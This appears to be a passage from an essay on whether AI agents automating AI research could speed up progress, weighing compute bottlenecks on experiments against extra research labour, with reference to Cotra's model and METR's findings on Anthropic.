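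The argument about experiments is stronger, but it depends on whether extra labour can replace compute. In Cotra's model it can, with diminishing returns but no upper limit on research speed. With the same experiment compute, ten times the labour makes research about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it ten times as fast. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, catch mistakes before launching them and learn more from each result.

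Progress would reach a limit if some discoveries required large experiments that no amount of reasoning could replace. The 801 team's unanswered question about layer 15 suggests that pre-training research may depend on such experiments. In that case, agents might speed up post-training research first, because its trials need little compute, while a shortage of processors held back pre-training research. Returns would shift towards RL even if better pre-training would have helped more.

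So far the evidence from Anthropic points against a bottleneck. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious one that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how thorough it was. If Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating through 2027 while its experiment compute grows no faster than before, it will be hard to argue that experiments limit progress. The argument about judgement would fail if agents began to abandon weak strategies unprompted and did better as a result.
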